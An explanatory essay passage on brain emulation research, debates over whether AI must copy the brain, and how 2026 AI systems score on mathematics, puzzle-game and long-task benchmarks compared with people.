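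The Carboncopies Foundation promotes research on brain emulation, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a body that can already balance and walk hides the brain model's mistakes, because it can turn even a badly timed signal into a step. The surroundings were also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at any moment. The foundation wants developers to compare what happens inside the model with what happens inside a real fly. For example, real flies keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons, and an emulation should do the same.

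I expect a few lines of ordinary code (clean if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) would produce a similar video. But the signal that starts feeding most likely does depend on a real fly's wiring, because shuffling the connections in the original brain model almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9. Eon could test this by shuffling the connections in the virtual fly and publishing the results. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon hadn't released the code that joins the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't run the test. Shiu later told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

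### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, Google Research and Janelia released version 1.0 of the male fly's connectome. It has roughly 125 million synaptic connections, according to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026). Within days, programmers had connected it to Doom, Minecraft, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth set up the Doom version. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and his program translates the resulting activity into key presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the network will learn to avoid damage. In the Mario version, Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls.

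In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the code he could find for those demonstrations. He concluded that most of them don't show the connectome turning sensory input into suitable actions. The creator of the Beat Saber version had said that it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what was on the screen. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which either put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or used training to change its own connections.

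He is right that a good score means little here. A large network with fixed random connections also responds differently to different pictures, and a program can learn to turn those differences into key presses. To show that the fly's wiring helps, a programmer would have to repeat the training with shuffled wiring and get a worse result.

The new map may matter more for serious models than for games. Unlike FlyWire, it includes the nerve cord, which Mineault calls a potential game changer. A modeller could now try to produce walking from the fly's own wiring instead of using ready-made controllers. If that worked, it would be much stronger evidence than Eon's video.

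### Fish, rats and mice

For zebrafish larvae, recordings of brain activity are further along than wiring maps. In 2025 Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues turned their two-hour recording of a single larva into a public test, ZAPBench. A program receives either 4 or 256 successive scans of the brain and must predict the next 32, which cover about half a minute. The team held back one of the nine kinds of visual scene to test whether programs could handle a new one. Once the same fish's wiring is available, modellers will be able to measure how much it improves the predictions, which nobody has been able to do before for a whole vertebrate brain.

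Researchers have also modeled single circuits in the fish. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a model of the circuit that holds the eyes in position, which was based on the circuit's wiring and accurately predicted its activity. Other models have virtual bodies and reproduce the way a larva swims along with a moving background.

The best-known model of mammalian brain tissue came from Markram's Blue Brain Project in 2015. It represented about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The neurons had realistic shapes and ion channels, based on years of recordings from slices of tissue. Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a piece of cortex, so the team placed the neurons in a virtual block and used a program to put synapses at some of the points where the neurons' branches came close together, following statistics from real tissue.

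The team reported that this model reproduced a range of laboratory results without further tuning, and that a small change in calcium level could switch the tissue between synchronised and unsynchronised activity. This made the model useful for studying how cortex works in general. But it had no senses, body or ability to learn, and its wiring wasn't copied from a particular rat, so it couldn't do anything a rat does. Blue Brain put far more biological detail into each neuron than Shiu and colleagues did, but without a real wiring diagram it had no behaviour to check the model against.

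Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues took the opposite approach with mice in 2025. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of several mice watching films, and trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's response from the film, the mouse's eye movements and whether the mouse was running. The network could then predict responses to new films and to quite different images, such as moving dots. Adapting it to a new mouse took only a little extra data.

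These are probably the best predictions anyone has made for so many neurons in a mammal. People often call such a network a digital twin, but it is a simulation in the strict sense. Its internal units don't correspond to neurons in the mouse, and the connections between them come from training, not anatomy. The network has no counterpart to a particular synapse, so no one can remove one to find out what would happen if it failed. Surprisingly, though, what the network had learned about each neuron's responses also helped to predict the cell's type and some of its connections. So a simulation may help to build an emulation.

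### Has anyone modelled an animal's brain?

A contributor to Skeptic asked whether anyone had modelled the brain of any animal, however simple. The answer is still no, if "modelled" means making a copy that does what the animal does. No simulated worm finds food, avoids danger, looks for a mate and learns from experience. The fly model has about 91 per cent of the fly's neurons, so it narrowly meets Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for a whole brain. But it lacks most of what they require of even a minimal emulation, including neurons with several compartments, connections that change, and neuromodulators. They scored published models of all their chosen animals on ten such features. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

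The fly results are much harder to reconcile with the claim that simulation is impossible. Shiu and colleagues left out at least the 99.99 per cent of the physics that Tennenbaum thought a model needed. They ignored the neurons' shapes, their ion channels and nearly all their chemistry, and treated a hundred thousand different cells as identical. The model was still usually right on the questions they asked, sometimes when experts had expected the opposite. It shouldn't have worked this well if everything in a brain depended on every detail.

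A sceptic can fairly object that the questions were easy. They were mostly about whether a neuron becomes active within a second of a simple stimulus, in circuits that evolved to be wired in much the same way in every fly. Mineault makes the related point that a fly's wiring largely determines what its neurons do, whereas in mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. A model this simple could work for a fly's feeding reflex but fail for almost everything that interests us about a mouse.

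Comparing the worm and the fly also suggests that size isn't the main difficulty. The worm, with 302 neurons, has been harder to model than the fly, with 140,000, probably because so much of the worm's signalling happens outside the wiring or without spikes. The comparison doesn't show whether a mouse will be more like the worm or the fly.

Learning would be a good next test. Flies can learn to avoid a smell that has been paired with electric shocks, and researchers know a lot about the neurons involved. Modellers could add a rule for how synapses change, fit it to experiments with one smell, and then predict how flies would react to other smells and how soon they would forget. If the model succeeded with the real wiring and failed with shuffled wiring, it would be hard to keep arguing that computers can't capture what an insect's brain does. If it kept failing until the modellers added the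 chemistry inside each cell, the sceptics' complaint about missing detail would look much stronger.

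## Must a machine copy the brain to be intelligent?

If no simulated fly ever learned to avoid a smell, most AI researchers would carry on as before, because few of them are trying to simulate a brain. They expect to reach intelligence some other way, and if they can, the limits of brain simulation needn't limit machines. An essay in The Transmitter argues that the brain "holds no exclusive rights" on how to create intelligence, and notes that many of the developments behind AI's recent success have diverged from neuroscience.

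This reply contradicts Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broader claim that nobody will ever build a model that can behave intelligently in open-ended surroundings. That claim still rests on their view of complex systems and has the same gap, because the lack of a perfect model doesn't rule out a good-enough one.

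### Birds and aircraft

People who make this reply usually compare AI to flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, remark that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics. Nobody asks an aeronautical engineer for a machine that could fool a pigeon. (The Wrights did watch birds, and got the idea of steering by twisting the wings partly from them, so the break was less clean than the story suggests.)

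The comparison works for flight because the same physics covers both cases. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. This holds for a gliding gull and for an airliner. An engineer can see from it that wing area matters and feathers, as such, don't. Nobody has an equation like this for intelligence. The nearest thing is a set of "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as engineers add data and computing power, but they don't predict which abilities the model will gain. So AI researchers who leave something out of the brain are guessing that it is a feather and not a wing.

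The comparison also depends on agreement about the goal. An airliner can't land on a twig, find its own food or raise chicks, but it doesn't need to, because we built it for transport. Someone who asks whether machines could rival human intelligence may have the whole range of human abilities in mind, including some that a machine built for a narrower purpose could lack.

For a single well-defined task, though, the reply is very strong. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use sorting as an example. Many different procedures will put a list in order, and a brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out any of them with the same result. Van Rooij and colleagues are among the fiercest critics of claims about human-level AI, yet they accept that different mechanisms can do the same job. The dispute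 is over whether anyone can find one that does the job of a mind.

### An artificial unit and a neuron

AI did start with the brain. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued in 1943 that each neuron could be treated as a logic device that is either on or off, and that networks of such devices could do simple calculations. The units in today's networks are descendants of theirs. A unit with two inputs works out

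y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections, and b is a constant. A common choice for f keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 1, strengths of 0.8 and −0.3, and b at 0.1, the output is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2.

If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.8 too low. Training adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error, in proportion to the input that came through it. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, while w₂ and b each rise by 0.08. The same inputs now give 0.42 − 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.38, which is closer to 1. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Engineers repeat these adjustments over enormous numbers of examples.

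| | Artificial unit | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one number | in most neurons, spikes whose timing can matter |
| What it does with its inputs | adds them up | transforms them in its dendrites first |
| Effect on others | can excite some units and inhibit others | usually does one or the other |
| What changes a connection | an error calculated for the whole network | activity near the synapse, and neuromodulators |
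| When it learns | mostly before use | throughout life |

Backpropagation is probably the hardest of these to find in a brain. It needs the error to travel backwards through connections of exactly the same strength as the forward ones, and synapses mostly work in one direction. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that artificial networks could still learn when the errors came back through fixed random connections instead. Brains may therefore do something with a similar effect, but nobody has shown that they do.

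Language models also learn from far more data than children do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A child may hear or read about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, roughly a hundred thousand times less.

Researchers disagree about how far AI has left neuroscience behind. In October 2026 The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page carried an interview in which David Sussillo, who has worked in both fields, describes their "divergent paths" and where they might still meet. Two commentaries on the same page defend the influence of neuroscience. According to one, citation graphs may underestimate it because people carried ideas between the fields without necessarily citing them. According to the other, the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is still rising. Sussillo seems to want more contact between the fields. According to a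 summary by the software podcast PodRocket, a March 2026 conversation with him covered whether AI has become locked into one kind of chip and one kind of network, the transformer (the design behind large language models), and why studying the brain may be the only way past AI's present limits. That would make the brain a source of ideas, which is a much weaker claim than saying engineers must copy it.

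### Do networks come to resemble brains anyway?

A network might come to work like a brain without anyone intending it, if there are only a few good ways to recognise an object or follow a sentence. Researchers test this with "brain scores", which they usually compute like this:

1. They show the same pictures or sentences to an animal or person and to a trained network, and record the activity in both.
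2. Using some of the items, they fit a weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each neuron's response, or each small region's in a brain scan.
3. They use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining items, and correlate these predictions with the real responses.
4. They correct for the neurons' own variability, which keeps even a perfect model from reaching a correlation of 1.

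If the correlation is 0.5 and the best possible is 0.7, the network explains (0.5 ÷ 0.7)², or about 51 per cent, of the variation that any model could explain. Some teams don't square the ratio, so they would report 71 per cent for the same data.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in pictures, without using brain recordings. Its top layer explained nearly half of the explainable variation in neurons' responses in a high-level visual area of monkeys. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of human brain activity. The best explained close to 100 per cent of the explainable variation in two sets of recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain recordings better.

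These results made many people think that AI was converging on the brain's solutions. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues that the results show much less. In ordinary photographs, different features go together. Elephants have both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin, so a network that relied on skin texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. To find out which feature a network uses, researchers have to separate them, for example with a picture of a cat that has elephant skin. People call this a cat, but standard networks of the late 2010s mostly called it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by such experiments, which psychologists have been doing on people for a century, instead of by a single score on a large set of pictures.

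They're right about the scores, but the example is out of date. In 2023 a very large vision network from Google classified images by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for people.

The language scores had a more basic problem, which Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found when they reanalysed Schrimpf's data in 2024. Neighbouring sentences from the same passage had been divided between the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading, and a trivial model based only on which scans were close together in time predicted the main set of scans better than the language models did. With a proper split, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of single words accounted for most of what the language models could still predict.

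More recent work suggests that the convergence stops. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf found that, across more than 600 vision networks, larger ones kept making more human-like choices, but their match with neurons levelled off. The same year, Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues found that a language model's skill at predicting the next word stops tracking its brain score once the model surpasses human proficiency. Models can still get better at predicting brain activity if they are trained to do so. That year, a team at Meta won a competition to predict brain scans of people watching films by combining AI models for text, sound and video and then training the combination on scans.

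In Brain Inspired's *BI 209 Aran Nayebi*, Nayebi discusses a stricter standard he proposes, the "NeuroAI Turing Test". A model passes if its internal activity is as similar to an animal's as another animal's is. A network can be useful without passing. The 2025 results are fairly good evidence for the AI researchers' reply, since the systems kept improving after they stopped becoming more like brains. These results also make it harder to cite brain scores as proof that the systems think as we do.

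### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that AI was missing something that every person has. The programs of his time followed explicit rules about symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he held that human skill doesn't work like that:

1. A rule has to be applied, and knowing when it applies takes judgement. If that judgement were also a rule, it would need another rule, and so on for ever.
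2. People stop the regress because they already know their way about. To recognise a chair, one draws on knowing how bodies bend and get tired, and what people do at tables.
3. Nobody could list this background, because it's mostly a matter of skill and not of facts.
4. People have it because they have bodies and needs and grew up among other people. A program has none of these.

The first and third steps of Dreyfus's argument don't apply to a program that learns from examples, as with Jaeger's argument about relevance. A trained network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, which its makers can't read off as rules either. In this respect, Dreyfus's account of skill describes modern AI better than it describes the programs he attacked.

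He anticipated this in the introduction to a new edition in 1992. He accepted that networks avoid the problem with rules, but said they would have trouble generalising. Any set of examples fits countless patterns, and a network may learn one that no person would. To generalise as we do, he thought, it would need to share our needs and emotions and have a body like ours. The cat with elephant skin is a good example of the problem with generalising that he described.

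Large language models complicate Dreyfus's argument, because they learn much of the background from what people have written about things like chairs, tiredness and dinner parties. It is harder to judge what text leaves out. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which argues for more realistic experiments and models in cognitive science, cites a 2017 study of the trolley problem, in which one can save several people by sacrificing one. People's moral judgements in virtual reality were very different from those they gave after reading a description. A system trained on text might therefore learn what people say about such a situation but not what they would do in it. However, machines can also learn from video, robots and practice in simulated worlds, so this looks like a limit of text as training data. Dreyfus would have to explain why no machine could have a body enough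 like ours, and for many kinds of work a machine doesn't need to generalise exactly as we do.

### What animals are born with

A young squirrel can leap between branches within months and a foal can walk within hours. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals don't have time to learn such things from scratch. Most of what they do depends on wiring that their genes lay down, which learning then adjusts. Comparing a network's training to a child's learning is therefore misleading, because the training also has to produce what the child inherits through evolution.

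The genes can't specify the wiring connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or 6 × 10⁹ bits in total. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would need

10¹⁴ × 36 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

Specifying every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome could hold, even if the genome did nothing else. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks this "genomic bottleneck" helps, because rules that short have to capture something general.

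It's a persuasive explanation of why AI needs so much data, but it gives no reason to think that machines can't catch up. Engineers can build in structure, as evolution did. The best-known example is the convolutional network, which scans a whole picture with the same small detectors, so if it learns to recognise a cat in one corner, it can also recognise one in another. The idea came partly from studies of the visual cortex. Engineers can also pay for more data, which is mostly what they have done.

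In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle the world as skilfully as its living counterpart. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The group, which includes Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern AI, argues that neuroscience would speed up progress in AI, but does not claim that AI is impossible without it. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Zador suggested looking to evolution and development for ways to learn from less data, to animals for ways to balance many goals, and to neurons' spikes for ways to save energy.

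### A proof that learning to act like a person is intractable

AI researchers sometimes appeal to a theorem that a large enough artificial neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as one likes. If human behaviour is such a function, some network can closely match it. Landgrebe and Smith reject this argument, and it is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem shows only that suitable connection strengths exist and gives no way to find them.

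Van Rooij and colleagues concentrate on the finding. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and that some program behaves like a person. They claim to prove that no method could find one from data in a feasible time. Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has every advantage:

- She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, with no errors or bias.
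- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does the job exists, and it fits in her computer's memory.
- She only has to succeed some of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better than chance.

They describe a situation s as a string of n ones and zeros. Of all the possible behaviours B, a smaller set B_s is human-like in that situation. Her program A must satisfy

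Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are two behaviours and one is human-like, that chance is 50 per cent. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a success rate of 50.01 per cent would be enough.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always gets the label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.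 The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best one does noticeably better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
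5. This would solve the puzzle quickly and almost always correctly. Since nobody can do that, Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", a system that may look impressive but is wrong in an astronomical number of situations. They say the same about AI meant to reproduce a single capacity, such as language or perception.

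Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes it also works on examples from an arbitrary puzzle. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the pictures people look at have edges and objects. A method might exploit that structure and fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method learns every learnable-looking pattern, but computer scientists already knew that.

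He also shows that the proof would rule out things networks can already do. It doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no network could learn to label them, but networks have done that since 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

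According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof allows only data that a computer could generate efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little. A computer can efficiently generate scrambled codes that nobody can learn to predict, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like such codes.

The best repair might start from van Rooij and colleagues' own point that a person with pen and paper can carry out any computation. Some human behaviour would then be as unpredictable as an encrypted message, because a person could encrypt one by hand. Guerzhoy considers this case too. If the examples include the intermediate steps, they become much easier to learn from, and the procedure may already exist as a computer program that the system could learn. If the examples leave out a secret key, no learner could succeed, but another person would fail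 too, and nobody would call that person unintelligent for it.

He claims only that nobody has proved that learning to behave like a person is infeasible, not that it is feasible. To prove it infeasible, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that no built-in structure, like the kind convolutional networks have for pictures, makes the task manageable. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim of intractability in a 2026 paper for psychologists. In Radboud University's announcement of the paper, van Rooij says that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

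Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That makes their conclusion hard to refute, because they can attribute any success to a weak test. Even a repaired theorem would apply only to producing human-like behavior from examples of human behavior. It wouldn't cover copying the program by scanning a brain, or rule out a machine that does a job better than people by methods no person uses, as chess programs have done for decades.

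## How do the AI systems of 2026 compare with people and animals?

Unlike a chess program, a single large AI system in 2026 can prove a theorem, write software and plan meals for someone with diabetes. It therefore makes sense to compare it with a person across many kinds of work, and with an animal at the things animals do. The systems do far better in some of these comparisons than in others.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

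FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has about 50 research-level problems, each with a definite answer that software can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, lists 87.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

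The first and last of these scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. But the corrections explain only part of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best system of July 2025 would still have missed about nine-tenths of the rest.

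OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, at the time of the GPT-5.4 test, had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of them and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The difference isn't statistically significant, and cheating would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but the comparison doesn't cover Astra.

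Mathematicians already knew the answers to these problems. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had achieved a much bigger result by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is a second-hand account. A successful check in Lean would show that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but mathematicians would still need to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

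The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of AI companies, think people should be wary of such announcements. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), Gebru and Bender (2026) write that experts examined that summer's mathematical results and found them less novel than they had looked. They wrote this in September, before the Riemann announcement. If that proof holds up, it will be very hard to argue that it is less novel than it looked.

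### Games without instructions

A system might do well at mathematics because it has read so much mathematics. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is meant to test what a system can learn on the spot. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public first played the games. ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles, and people were able to solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is a fairly demanding standard because it leaves out anyone who didn't finish.

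The best AI system scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, described it as the only known general test of this kind that AI systems hadn't yet mastered. Six months later Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

The two harnesses differ in what information the model keeps as it plays. Models like Astra produce a long stretch of private reasoning before they act. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier private reasoning, and the software compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

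| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort under the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort under the Standard harness. OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations.

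Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol got its score under the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's score.

The adapter probably makes for a fairer comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

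ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The original paper also warned that developers can train their systems on material aimed at a well-known test, a practice that had weakened earlier ARC tests. Even so, Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the view that these systems can only repeat what they were trained on.

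### How long a task can an AI system finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that covers more practical work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains the method:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI systems attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time people needed.
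4. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the system's "50 per cent time horizon".

A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the system itself may spend only five minutes on each. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

By spring 2026 METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the best systems reliably. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the system fails. With so few of these, a couple of lucky or unlucky results could move the estimate by many hours.

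On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

Nobody would keep an employee who failed half the time, so critics prefer to look at 80 per cent success. That horizon is always shorter, and how much shorter depends on the shape of the curve. METR's curve is equivalent to

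P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/k). With k at 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. With a flatter curve, it is an even smaller fraction.

### The same systems at real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for tasks its researchers gave to AI agents. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished without human help. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks.

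| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks, but k fell from 1 to about 0.66, which means they still failed quite often on short ones. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80 per cent figures depend on extending it to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

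Still, the writer and investor Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more of the data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the newest models are 33 and 41 times higher.

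Some of that gap is to be expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who specialises in the work might be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Researchers have probably also been giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rate. But Naam has good grounds for saying that the charts are little guide to how far anyone can rely on these systems at work.

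The success rate also depends greatly on the kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's figures of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 58 per cent for analysis, and 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

Outside tests of real work have had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported on two attempts to have AI agents answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

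METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such tasks too. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

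This pattern follows from how companies train the models. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can check a calculation in a fraction of a second, but it may take a year to find out whether a research idea was good. Researchers don't yet know how much of what a model learns from easily checked problems carries over to problems that are hard to check.

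AI performance on everyday tasks falls somewhere in between. OpenAI asked about 100 users to describe errands they wanted help with and how to grade the results. In OpenAI's test of its own product, Astra scored 80 per cent overall, against 49.3 per cent for a model from the previous December, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the next version solves extremely hard problems but often can't tell what the user wanted. Google DeepMind considered simple questions enough of a problem to launch a benchmark for them. It checks whether a model still answers an easy question correctly when someone asks it again or changes the wording slightly, according to Levytam (2026) in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*.

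### Pianos and laundry

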